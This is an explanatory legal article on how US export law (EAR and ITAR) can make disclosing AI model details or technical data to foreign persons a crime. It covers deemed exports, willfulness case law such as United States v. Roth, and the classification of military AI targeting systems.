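# How US export law can make an AI insider's disclosure a crime

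## What US export law counts as an export of information

US export law applies to information as well as goods. Sending a missile part or an advanced chip to another country may require a federal licence, and so may sending the drawings, source code or know-how behind it. Most of this law is in two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both commercial and military applications. The State Department issues the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defense articles, along with related services and technical data. The EAR are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the ITAR on the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), and both statutes make willful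 violations a crime.

Both sets of rules can also treat a conversation inside the United States as an export. For example, an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco might be exporting information by explaining an unreleased model at a whiteboard to a new colleague who is in the country on a work visa, even though no file crosses a border.

Probably yes, and probably without breaking any law. The two answers are compatible because the rules define "export" very broadly and then require a licence for only some exports. To get from the whiteboard to a conclusion, a lawyer would work through five questions:

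1. Is the information subject to the EAR or the ITAR at all?
2. Does it fall under an entry on a control list?
3. Who receives it, and which country does that person count as?
4. Does a licence requirement apply to this information, recipient, country and use?
5. If one does, is there an exception that covers the case?

### When a conversation is an export

Two branches of the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) matter here. The first covers any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, including an email to Toronto or a laptop carried abroad in hand luggage. This branch depends only on place, so sending a file to an American citizen in London is an export.

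The whiteboard example falls under the second branch. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. Congress also included the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States in the statutory definition of "export", in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the government's June 2026 order to the AI company Anthropic, describes Congress as having ratified the deemed-export idea by acquiescence, but the Act states it expressly.

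The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines a release as either a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person. The inspection must actually reveal the technology or code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. Walking a foreign visitor past a screen full of code is therefore probably not a release, but telling a foreign colleague how the model's training works is.

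Under a separate rule, anyone who uses a password or decryption key to cause a release needs the same authorisation as someone exporting the material directly. The rule covers a release "to yourself or another person", so a foreign engineer who opens controlled files with a borrowed password can violate it even when acting alone.

The ITAR definitions, in the Department of State's *22 CFR Part 120*, are similar. Sending or taking a defense article out of the country is an export, and so is releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States, whether by inspection, by conversation or by opening encrypted files. Part 125 of the same rules requires a licence for oral, visual or documentary disclosure to foreign persons by any medium, including telephone and electronic means.

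Under one ITAR provision, sending unclassified technical data abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of a set strength protects it all the way. The intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or somebody authorised to receive the data. The data also must not go to or come from a list of proscribed countries. An engineer can use this provision to keep a backup on a server in Ireland. It mostly doesn't help people who use secure messaging, because it does not cover a message to a foreign colleague who can decrypt and read it without such authorisation.

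The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* rewrote these definitions. Both came out on the same day, as part of a plan for a common control list and common regulations. BIS acknowledged then that they covered only some of the terms that needed harmonising, and several differences remain.

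The EAR's deemed-export rule covers technology and source code "but not object code". Source code is what programmers write and people can read. A compiler turns it into object code, which a computer runs and people mostly cannot follow. An engineer may therefore give a foreign colleague in California a compiled program to run without making a deemed export. Emailing the same program to Toronto is still an export, because the first branch of the definition covers any item, and the EAR count all software as an item. The ITAR have no matching exclusion. Their definition of technical data includes software directly related to defense articles, in whatever form.

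Model weights fit this scheme badly. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and with the model's architecture they make a working copy. Nobody writes them or compiles them from something a person wrote. The export definition mentions neither weights nor models. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, citing the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". That seems the better reading, since whoever holds the weights holds nearly everything the developer paid for. Still, a defense lawyer could reply that weights are machine-executable and close to unreadable, like object code. That argument would help only if the weights were handed over inside the United States, because their classification doesn't affect whether sending them abroad is an export.

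### Information inside and outside the rules

The EAR calls controlled know-how "technology", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 772.1 Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* defines as information "necessary" to develop, make or run an item, or to install, service, repair or rebuild one. The information can take any form, including speech, diagrams, formulae, manuals and whatever a person can learn by looking. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. An account of how a company trained its unreleased model fits the definition of "technology" comfortably.

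The EAR's definition of technology covers only information "necessary" to build or run something, which excludes much of an AI company's confidential information. Nobody could train a model from a salary table, or from minutes showing that the board argued about a launch date. Such documents may be trade secrets, and handing them over may breach a contract, but they are not technology under the EAR.

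The ITAR use the term "technical data" mainly for information required for the design, development, production, operation, repair, testing or modification of defense articles, plus a few related activities. The term also covers classified information about defense articles and certain related military items, information under an invention secrecy order (a government order that keeps a patent application secret), and software directly related to defense articles. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach, as well as basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system. Explaining gradient descent to a foreign student is therefore not an ITAR matter, even if the teacher works on missile guidance.

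Both regimes also leave out information that is already public. Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the rules, once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 rule lists subscriptions, libraries, open conferences and public websites as examples. Some manuscripts sent to editors also qualify, which matters for journalists and is covered in a later section. There are exceptions for certain encryption software and gun files.

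The ITAR's counterpart to "published" information is information in the "public domain", meaning information available through a list of mostly older channels: newsstands and bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, and conferences in the United States that the public can attend. The list does not include the internet, and the nearest entry is public release in any form *after approval* by the responsible government department or agency. A paper that a company posts on its website is therefore published under the EAR, but if the company posted missile data the same way, there could be a dispute about whether the data had entered the public domain.

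The other large exclusion is for fundamental research, which the EAR defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that arises from such research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion is not limited to universities, so a corporate lab that actually publishes its work can use it. The ITAR exclusion is narrower and applies only to accredited US institutions of higher learning. A university loses it by taking government money that comes with specific access and dissemination controls, or by accepting other restrictions on publication.

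Neither exclusion helps the engineer at the whiteboard much. The company has published nothing about this model, and it keeps the training methods secret for commercial reasons, a restriction that takes research out of the "fundamental" category. So the answer to the first of the five questions is yes.

### The control lists

The second question is whether a list covers the information. The ITAR list, the US Munitions List, groups defense articles into categories, and most categories end with the technical data and services directly related to those articles. Anyone unsure whether the list covers something can file a form asking the State Department. Under the regulations, the department must give a preliminary response within ten working days, and the applicant can request faster handling if there is no final answer after 45 days. An article's intended use after export, whether military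 or civilian, does not by itself determine whether the list covers it.

Each entry on Commerce's list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit identifies one of ten categories (3 is electronics, 4 is computers, and 5 is telecommunications and information security). The letter identifies one of five groups, including A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. An ECCN beginning "4E" therefore concerns technology for computers. Each entry also lists reasons for control, which an exporter checks against a Country Chart to see which destinations need a licence.

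Most ordinary things are on neither list. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own are classed as EAR99, and most of them need no licence for most destinations.

Commercial general-purpose AI models have so far been unlisted. Commerce created an entry for the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, but announced that May that it was rescinding the rule (discussed in its own section below). In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models. Until then, access to them had been under no export control restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Even when a model is unlisted, its developers may know other information that is listed, because the same company may hold chip-design information or encryption technology that has an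 ECCN.

### Who the recipient is, and which country that means

The third question starts with the recipient's immigration status. For the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines a foreign person as any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected individual under a provision of immigration law that takes in refugees and people with asylum. The term also covers foreign governments, international organisations and companies that are not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States. The ITAR definition has the same effect. (Anyone who checks the EAR text will find that it refers to the ITAR definition as 22 CFR 120.16. That is an old number; the definition is now at 120.63.)

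Explaining a controlled design to a permanent resident (a green card holder) in the United States is not a deemed export, even if that person's only citizenship is Chinese or Iranian. A work visa does not provide the same exemption, however long its holder has lived in the country.

Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency.

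Lin, a hypothetical researcher, was a Chinese citizen from birth until 2015, then became Canadian and gave up Chinese citizenship, and now works in Seattle on a US visa. If an American colleague explains EAR-controlled technology to Lin, that counts as an export to Canada, a destination for which most items on Commerce's list need no licence. If the colleague explains ITAR technical data, that counts as an export to both Canada and China. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for China, so a licence to share the data with Lin would be almost impossible to get.

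Permanent residency can also change the answer. If Lin had later become a permanent resident of Germany, the disclosure would count as an export to Germany under the EAR and to all three countries under the ITAR. If Lin had a US green card, neither rule would apply.

Boston College's compliance page *Key Definitions* makes the same contrast and lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can happen. An employer that holds both kinds of information has to know about its staff's former citizenships, even those given up decades ago.

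### Licence requirements and exceptions

The fourth question is whether the export needs a licence. Under the ITAR, anything on the Munitions List needs the State Department's approval before export to any country, unless an exemption applies. Lin's former citizenship affects the chance of getting that approval, but not whether it is required.

The EAR require licences more selectively than the ITAR. For a listed item, whether a licence is needed depends first on the item's entry and the Country Chart. An EAR99 item can still need a licence because of an embargoed destination, a recipient whom the government has barred, or a prohibited use such as work on weapons of mass destruction. BIS can also impose a requirement on one company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, like the one at issue in the Anthropic dispute. Finally, an export that would otherwise need a licence may go ahead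 without one if it meets the conditions of a licence exception in Part 740 of the EAR or of an exemption in the ITAR.

So the engineer has very likely made a deemed export of EAR99 technology to the colleague's country. For most colleagues from most countries, such an export is lawful without a licence, which is why American AI companies can employ many foreign researchers without getting a licence for each conversation.

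A small change of facts can reverse the result. If the model is software for guiding a weapon, the whole conversation may be ITAR technical data. If the conversation turns to a listed chip-making process, the EAR may require a licence for that part only. If BIS sends the company a letter about this particular model, a briefing that was lawful without a licence before the letter may need one afterwards.

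### Penalties

Both statutes provide for criminal and civil penalties, and the main difference between the two kinds is the violator's state of mind.

| | EAR, under ECRA | ITAR, under AECA |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal maximum for an individual | $1,000,000 fine, 20 years in prison, or both | $1,000,000 fine, 20 years in prison, or both |
| State of mind for the crime | willful | willful |
| Civil maximum per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

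The criminal maximums come from the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* for ECRA and *§ 2778. Control of arms exports and imports* (2012) for AECA. The civil figures rise with inflation in most years. The ECRA figure is $300,000 in the statute and now $374,474 after adjustment, according to the eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The Department of State (2025) set the AECA figure in January 2025. Neither figure rose in 2026, because a government shutdown had kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data the formula requires. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026) lists Commerce's export-control penalties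 and State's ITAR penalties among those affected.

Civil liability under ECRA is strict. The Secretary of Commerce may penalise a person "for each violation", and the provision does not require the person to have known anything. If the engineer explains a listed technology to someone who wrongly claims to hold a green card, and the export needed a licence, the engineer has committed a violation even if they honestly believed the claim. That belief can affect the size of the penalty, because ECRA lets Commerce set penalty levels by the seriousness of the violation, the culpability of the violator and any record of cooperation. Commerce must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it imposes a penalty.

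Some of ECRA's unlawful acts do explicitly require a mental element. One is transferring an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes not only certainty but also awareness that something is highly probable, which an official may infer from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. Someone who deliberately avoids asking about a colleague's citizenship may therefore still be found to have knowledge of it.

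An export violation is a crime only if it is willful. ECRA punishes a person who "willfully" commits, attempts or conspires to commit a violation, or who aids and abets one. The ITAR provision at 22 CFR 127.3, which CustomsMobile (2012) reproduces, applies to anyone who willfully violates the Act or its regulations, or who willfully makes false statements or omissions in a licence application. Courts have read "willfully" to mean, roughly, that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The outcome of the prosecution in the next section depended on exactly what the defendant had to know.

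In addition to the sentence, a person convicted under ECRA can forfeit the technology and property used in the violation, and Commerce may bar them from exporting anything for up to ten years. Commerce may impose the same bar after convictions under several other laws, including AECA and three sections of the federal criminal code on espionage and classified information.

### How export control differs from classification

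People worried about disclosing secrets to foreigners usually think first of classified information. A government official classifies information by deciding, under an executive order, that it needs protection and marking it. The people given access to it hold clearances and have signed nondisclosure agreements with the government.

Information can be subject to export control even if it is unclassified, privately owned and unmarked. Whether it counts as technology or technical data depends on what it is about and what a person could do with it, so a startup's engineers can create controlled information without any official knowing that it exists. The ITAR's encryption provision applies only to unclassified technical data, so it would have no effect if the rules did not cover such data.

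The EAR apply regardless of what the holder of the information has signed. They address "you", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as any person, whether a US or foreign citizen, so an intern, a contractor, a former employee and someone who found a memory stick are all in the same position. A confidentiality agreement with an employer is a separate matter of contract, and breaking one is not in itself an unlicensed export. The employer's permission does not replace a licence either, so a chief executive who approves a briefing for a foreign partner can violate the rules along with the engineer who gives it.

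The two systems also restrict different recipients. Classified information is off limits to an American reporter without a clearance, but unclassified export-controlled information is not. The ITAR expressly exclude from "export" the transfer of technical data to a US person within the United States, and under the EAR a release to an American in the United States is not a deemed export. The engineer could give the whiteboard talk to any citizen in San Francisco, cleared or not, without exporting anything. This holds only if the information is meant to go no further than that citizen, because ECRA also makes it unlawful to cause a violation, or to transfer an item knowing that someone is about to export it without the required licence.

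## United States v. Roth: sharing military research with foreign students

In September 2008, a federal jury in Knoxville, Tennessee, convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired professor of electrical engineering, of exporting military data without a licence. Most of the exports took place inside Tennessee, where Roth let two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, see research he was doing for the US Air Force. It was the first conviction for a deemed export, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*.

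### The drone project and the warnings

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, upheld Roth's conviction and set out the facts in *United States v. Roth* (Martin, 2011). In May 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth owned a minority stake, to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices use electrically charged gas to influence the airflow around an aircraft. Roth worked as a consultant. Phase I of the project covered the design, and Phase II was to test the actuators in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft.

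For Phase II, Roth proposed two research assistants: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Daniel Sherman, Roth's former student and a principal of the company, objected to Dai. They agreed that Bonds would work at the company with the export-controlled data and Dai would work at the university without it. This arrangement lasted about two months. Around July 2005 the company, with Roth's consent, told Bonds to start sending Dai his weekly reports, according to Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie's *Government's Trial Brief*, the prosecutors' pretrial account of the case. That autumn the company also installed the Force Stand, which measured the forces the actuators produced, in the university lab, where Dai used it routinely.

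In spring 2006 Dai was finishing a doctorate, and Roth wanted Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian citizen, as a replacement. The company's project manager refused on May 3, "for obvious security reasons". Roth then asked Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer, to have the university apply for a licence for Nourgostar. Witherspoon learned from this request that Dai had been on the project for a year without one. Roth argued that the research was in the public domain. Witherspoon disagreed, and on May 8 sent Roth an email quoting the contract's export control clause. Witherspoon also warned him not to take anything from Phase II on his coming trip to China, and the company's managers warned him again on May 12.

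Roth left for China within days. He took a weekly report on paper, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop holding the company's proposal to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for a second weapons project. While in China, he had Dai email him a draft paper containing Phase II data through a Chinese professor's account. When Roth landed in Detroit on May 26, customs officers found him carrying the weekly report and a printed copy of Witherspoon's email.

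### Deemed exports and exports to China

The prosecutors had to prove that Roth exported something on the Munitions List or caused its export, that he had no licence, and that he acted willfully. They did not have to prove that the disclosures harmed anyone. Their brief ties the fifteen export counts to particular acts, although its numbering of the last few is inconsistent.

| Act | Where the information went | Kind of export |
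|---|---|---|
| Bonds emailed Dai six weekly reports | A Chinese citizen in Tennessee | Deemed export |
| The project manager emailed Dai two quarterly reports | A Chinese citizen in Tennessee | Deemed export |
| Dai tested actuators on the Force Stand under Roth's supervision | A Chinese citizen in Tennessee | Defense service to a foreign person |
| Nourgostar toured the lab and heard a detailed explanation of the Force Stand | An Iranian citizen in Tennessee | Deemed export |
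| Roth emailed Nourgostar the draft paper in 2007 | An Iranian graduate student at the university | Deemed export |
| Roth carried reports and the DARPA proposal on his trip | China | Export abroad |
| Dai emailed the draft paper to Roth | China | Export abroad |

At least ten of the fifteen counts therefore concerned people who were in Tennessee at the time. The count about Dai's testing did not depend on any document. Under the ITAR, a "defense service" includes helping or training a foreign person to design, test or use a defense article, whether in the United States or abroad.

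The China counts depended on where the data went. Carrying technical data out of the country is an export even if nobody reads it, so it did not matter that neither Roth nor anyone else opened the files on the flash drive or laptop during the trip. The emailed paper was also an export because it left the country, even though its recipient was an American who had helped to write it.

Roth argued on appeal that none of this was military data, because the next tests would have used a commercially available aircraft. Martin rejected the argument. The controls covered every stage of the project, since its final aim was to put actuators on military drones. (The next section considers what this means for AI models.)

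After seven days of evidence, the jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, all fifteen export counts and one count of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Convicted of Arms Export Violations* (2008). Prosecutors based the wire fraud charge on the theory that Roth had cheated the university of his honest services. At the time, each export count carried up to ten years in prison, half of today's maximum. Judge Thomas Varlan sentenced Roth to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Roth began serving the sentence only after his appeals failed, and left prison in February 2015.

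The company pleaded guilty to ten counts, according to the Department of Justice's *Tennessee Technology Company Pleads Guilty to Arms Export Control Act Violations*. The Department of Justice also announced that Sherman had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Sherman had objected to both foreign students and warned Roth about China, but he had gone along with the project while Dai worked on it.

### What Roth had to know

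The Arms Export Control Act does not define "willfully". Roth asked the trial judge to tell the jury that the government had to prove he knew the data and equipment were on the Munitions List. The judge refused, and instead told the jury that it could convict Roth only if he had "the specific intent to do something he knew was unlawful", and not if he had merely been negligent, made a mistake or believed in good faith that he was acting lawfully.

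The Sixth Circuit had never ruled on the point, so Martin turned to *Bryan v. United States* (Stevens, 1998), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Sillasse Bryan, who had resold pistols on Brooklyn street corners without a federal dealer's licence. Bryan had used other people to buy the guns in Ohio and had promised them that he would file off the serial numbers, so he plainly knew that he was breaking the law. But there was no evidence that he had ever heard of the federal licensing requirement.

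Stevens distinguished acting "knowingly" from acting "willfully". A person acts knowingly if they know the facts, for example that a weapon has the features of a machine gun. To act willfully, a person must also know that the conduct is unlawful, but usually need not know which law forbids it. The Court had required more in cases about tax and about splitting up cash transactions to avoid reporting rules. In those cases the government must show that the defendant knew of the particular legal duty, because the laws are so technical that they could trap people doing something apparently innocent.

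Martin therefore had to decide whether exporting military data is more like dealing in guns or filing a tax return, and he decided it was more like dealing in guns. The export statute, like the gun statute, applies the word "willfully" to violations in general, not to knowledge of any particular list. Most other appeals courts had read the export statute that way. Martin also wrote that only "educated parties with atypical access" to military systems can export defense articles, so an ordinary citizen is unlikely to break the law by accident.

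Under *Roth*, the government must prove that the defendant knew the export was unlawful, but not that the defendant knew the item was on the Munitions List. The government also did not have to show that Roth had opened the DARPA proposal. Martin held that a jury could infer the required knowledge because Roth knew the proposal built on Phase II technology and had discussed the controlled Boeing information in it with Sherman.

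The comparison with guns is weaker for deemed exports than Martin allowed. Promising to file off a serial number is suspicious on its face, whereas sending a report to one's own research assistant is ordinary academic work, and whether it is a crime can depend on the assistant's nationality and the wording of a technical list. The good-faith part of the instruction protects an honest scientist under *Roth*. Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets* reported that Roth testified he had not believed he was breaking the law. The jury evidently did not accept his testimony.

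Witherspoon's email is damning evidence about the China trip, but it came too late to prove what Roth knew when Dai received the reports in 2005. The prosecution had other, less striking evidence for that period. Sherman had told Roth in 2004 that the money would come from a class of defense research funds that Roth knew came with export controls. Roth's project plan of October 2004 noted the controls. He had also signed a subcontract just below a clause headed "Export-Controlled Data Restrictions", and everyone involved knew why Bonds and Dai had started on separate work.

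Not every court uses the *Roth* test. Dedrick and colleagues counted nine federal appeals courts that had ruled on willfulness in export cases by 2008. Five followed *Bryan* and the other four were unclear. According to SCOTUSblog's *Roth v. United States*, Roth asked the Supreme Court to settle whether an intent to break "any law whatsoever" is enough, and the Court declined on October 3, 2011. Davis and McVey (2014), in *Fourth Circuit Holds That Defendant Can Be Guilty of Criminal Violation*, describe a later ruling consistent with the *Roth* test, against a US diplomat who had tried to ship ammunition to Jordan. The Seventh Circuit disagreed in 2015. According to ISBA's *U.S. v. Dobek*, it held that a trial judge should have required the jury to find that the defendant knew the items were on the list, but that the error was harmless because the other evidence was so strong.

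The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is the important court for most AI companies. Its 1976 test, which the prosecutors quoted in Roth's case, is whether the defendant violated "a known legal duty not to export the proscribed articles". This is close to the test in *Roth*, but the duty the defendant knew about must be a duty not to export. All of these rulings concern weapons law or older export statutes. ECRA also uses the word "willfully", and the Justice Department took the position in 2008 that *Bryan* governs every export control case, so a court would probably apply much the same test to an AI company's civilian technology.

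### When the proof of knowledge fails

In *United States v. Pulungan*, Easterbrook (2009) threw out a conviction that had carried a 48-month sentence, the same as Roth's. Doli Pulungan had tried to buy 100 riflescopes and ship them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. He lied to his business associates about the quantity and destination because he believed the United States had an arms embargo on Indonesia. The embargo had ended two years earlier, but the scopes still needed an export licence if they were "manufactured to military specifications". The State Department had decided in 2003 that they were, and had told the manufacturer but not published the decision.

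The government could not show that Pulungan knew any of this. Its best evidence was a printout from a shopping website with the warning "We cannot export this item outside the U.S." Easterbrook replied that shops have many reasons not to ship abroad, and that Amazon put a similar notice on a chocolate bar. Pulungan's lies showed that he intended to violate an embargo, but that embargo did not exist. Easterbrook doubted that intent to break one law can substitute for intent to break a quite different one.

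*Pulungan* is weaker authority than it looks, because the government had conceded that it must prove Pulungan knew the legal rules, and Easterbrook expressly left open whether that concession was right. A prosecutor today would not make the same concession. Still, Easterbrook's reasoning about a defendant who thinks he is breaking a different law matters for anyone who leaks from an AI company. Suppose an engineer who has never heard of export control sends a file to a friend in Berlin, believing that this is trade secret theft. Read literally, *Roth* might cover the engineer, who knew that the act was unlawful. Easterbrook's reasoning and the Ninth Circuit's formula both weigh against an export conviction. That seems the better view, since otherwise almost any dishonest disclosure to a foreigner could become an export crime. An engineer who knew only that the disclosure broke a confidentiality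 agreement would have an even stronger defence.

In *United States v. Wu*, Lynch (2013) limited the government's power in a different way. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. Two of the charges against them concerned phase shifters, microchips that the company exported in June 2006. At that time, government bodies disagreed about how to classify the chips. The Commerce Department had treated them as dual-use goods in 2002, but a Defense Department committee had told the manufacturer in 2003 that they belonged under the ITAR. The State Department ruled on one of the two models in December 2007, eighteen months after the export, and on the other only in a certificate for the trial.

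The trial judge told the jury to accept the State Department's determinations. Lynch held that this was unconstitutional because the government had to prove every part of the crime to the jury beyond a reasonable doubt, including that the chips fitted the Munitions List's description on the day of export. The court vacated both convictions on the phase shifters. In Roth's case, by contrast, the State Department had certified the reports and the Force Stand as defense articles, and the Sixth Circuit treated their status as a question of law.

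The ruling should help a defendant whose information no official had classified when they shared it. It helps less when the control list defines items by numerical specifications. Wu and Wei had also exported signal converters on Commerce's list, and the trial judge had given the jury a similar instruction about those. But the list covered converters rated to work from minus 55 to 125 degrees Celsius, and no one disputed that theirs were, so Lynch called the error harmless and upheld those counts. Lynch also upheld the conspiracy conviction. People can be guilty of conspiring to export controlled goods even if the goods turn out not to be controlled, because the crime is the agreement.

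### How records at work prove knowledge

Defendants seldom admit that they knew an export was illegal. Prosecutors prove it from records and behaviour, and a workplace produces plenty of both.

Signatures and training are the simplest evidence of what a defendant knew. Roth had signed the subcontract. Ronald Dobek, who shipped military aircraft parts to Venezuela, had certified that he understood the products were under ITAR control, according to Justia's *International Trade Opinion Summaries*. Chi Mak, an engineer convicted by a jury of trying to export submarine technology documents to China, had extensive export-control training, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Chi Mak*. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2012.

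Emails and ignored advice can be worse for a defendant, because they show how the defendant reacted to a warning. Wei wrote to Wu in 1997 that UPS had said a part needed a licence. Staff raised the subject for years, and several testified that Wei laughed off their concerns or accused them of insubordination. In 2007 the US office manager, Stephen Gigliotti, came back shaken from a one-day compliance meeting and proposed new procedures. Wu told him he was overreacting. When Gigliotti tried again that October, Wu replied, "I'm not afraid to go to jail," and asked whether Gigliotti was. Gigliotti resigned a day later.

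Markings can also be evidence, if they refer to export law. All but one page of the DARPA proposal on Roth's laptop carried the words "Proprietary and Export Controlled Information". Wu's suppliers had marked their price quotations with warnings that named the State Department and the relevant category of the Munitions List. By that standard, a stamp reading "confidential" or "internal only" proves little, since companies also put it on salary tables. The notice on the shopping website has the same weakness. The defendant must also have seen the warning. Lynch thought the jury could infer that Wu and Wei had seen the suppliers' warnings, because they managed the business closely and were in touch every day.

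Suppose two employees of an AI company each send the same controlled file to a former colleague abroad. One has completed the annual export course and recently received an email from the compliance team saying that files from this project need a licence. The other is a new contractor with no training. Both have violated the civil rules, which do not require knowledge, but only the first is easy to prosecute, because the company's training records and emails already contain most of the proof. An employer that takes more care over export control therefore creates more evidence of what its staff knew.

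Staying ignorant is still risky. The judge in Wu's case told the jury that it could convict if the defendants had deliberately avoided learning the chips' status, though the appeals court left open whether that instruction was correct. Training can also protect employees. General training shows that they knew some of the company's information was controlled, but not that they knew a particular file was, and it teaches them whom to ask. A written answer that no licence is needed would be about the best evidence of good faith, even if the answer turned out to be wrong. Roth also asked, but he went ahead after being told he should not.

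An employee also has less to gain than the company from reporting a violation. McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014) described a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting companies that fully disclosed their own violations, and noted that the policy did not cover individuals. Under such a policy, a company that discovers an employee's unlicensed export has good reason to report it, and the report may become evidence against the employee.

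### Access plans and discrimination law

Employers usually try to prevent deemed exports with an access plan, which sets out who may see which files, equipment and meetings. Roth's project had a simple plan that separated the two students, but it failed because it didn't separate the information they could see. The weekly reports were emailed to everyone, and the Force Stand was in the lab where Dai worked. At an AI company, the equivalents would be a shared code repository, an experiment log or a chat channel that the whole team can read. A plan also has to cover travel. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Found Guilty* concluded that employers need clear, enforced rules on sending information abroad and taking laptops there.

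It is generally illegal for an employer to simplify compliance by hiring only US citizens. Under a provision of immigration law, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, an employer with more than three employees may not discriminate by citizenship status when it hires or fires "protected individuals". These are US citizens and nationals, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The ITAR rely partly on the same provision to define who is not a foreign person, so the two laws are largely consistent, and an employer cannot use export law to justify turning away a green card holder.

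An exception allows citizenship requirements imposed by a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. If a government contract allows only citizens to do the work, the company may require citizenship for that work. It may not extend the requirement to its other jobs for convenience or because it finds the export rules confusing.

The protection against citizenship-status discrimination does not cover people on work visas, so a company may decline to hire one whose job would need an export licence. Export law does not require it to do so, since the company can apply for the licence or give the person work that involves no controlled information. Discrimination by national origin is a separate wrong, which export control does not excuse. An American citizen born in Tehran is a US person under both sets of export rules, so an access plan that keeps them out of a project because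 of their birthplace does not prevent any export.

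## AI built for the military: when model details are technical data

Suppose an AI company sells a general-purpose model that can interpret images, and a defense contractor licenses it for a pod that hangs under a military drone. The pod uses infrared and multispectral cameras to find vehicles, and the model has to tell a tank from a bus and pass the tank's position to the weapons crew. The AI company's engineers fine-tune the model for this job by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Their shared folder then holds the original model, the training data, the fine-tuned weights, the evaluation results and a manual for integrating the model into the pod.

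A Polish engineer on a work visa in the company's San Francisco office asks for access to the folder. Showing her any file that is ITAR technical data is an export to Poland, so the company needs the State Department's approval or an exemption. For any file that is only EAR technology, the company may not need a licence.

### Finding the system on the Munitions List

Under eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, an exporter first checks the Munitions List for an entry that covers the article, either by describing it specifically or through a catch-all for things "specially designed" for some purpose. A specific entry prevails over a catch-all. If nothing on the Munitions List fits, the exporter turns to Commerce's list, which has its own "600 series" entries for less sensitive military items. If nothing there fits either, the article is classified as EAR99.

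The pod's status has to be determined first, because the status of most of the files depends on the article they relate to. Several entries in the eCFR text of the list could cover this kind of system.

| Entry | What it covers | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| XII(c)(6)(iii) | Multispectral imaging systems that automatically classify or identify military or intelligence targets | The pod as described |
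| XII(c)(3) | Electro-optical target-detection systems specially designed for a military end user or another listed article | The pod as described |
| XII(c)(10) | Developmental electro-optical or infrared systems with Defense Department funding | The Pentagon pays for the pod's development |
| XII(a)(1) | Fire control systems | The pod helps to aim weapons |
| XII(b)(4) | Targeting systems that combine a laser rangefinder with listed guidance equipment | The contractor adds both |
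| XI(a)(3)(xxii) | Radar that recognises targets by their structure, such as tank versus car, at a resolution finer than 0.3 metres | The contractor replaces the cameras with radar |
| XI(a)(5) | Command, communications and surveillance systems, including some that network other defense articles | The model runs in a battle network |
| XI(b) | Electronic systems or software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyse the electromagnetic spectrum | The model sifts intercepted signals |

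The pod fits the first entry whatever its designers intended, since that entry does not use the words "specially designed".

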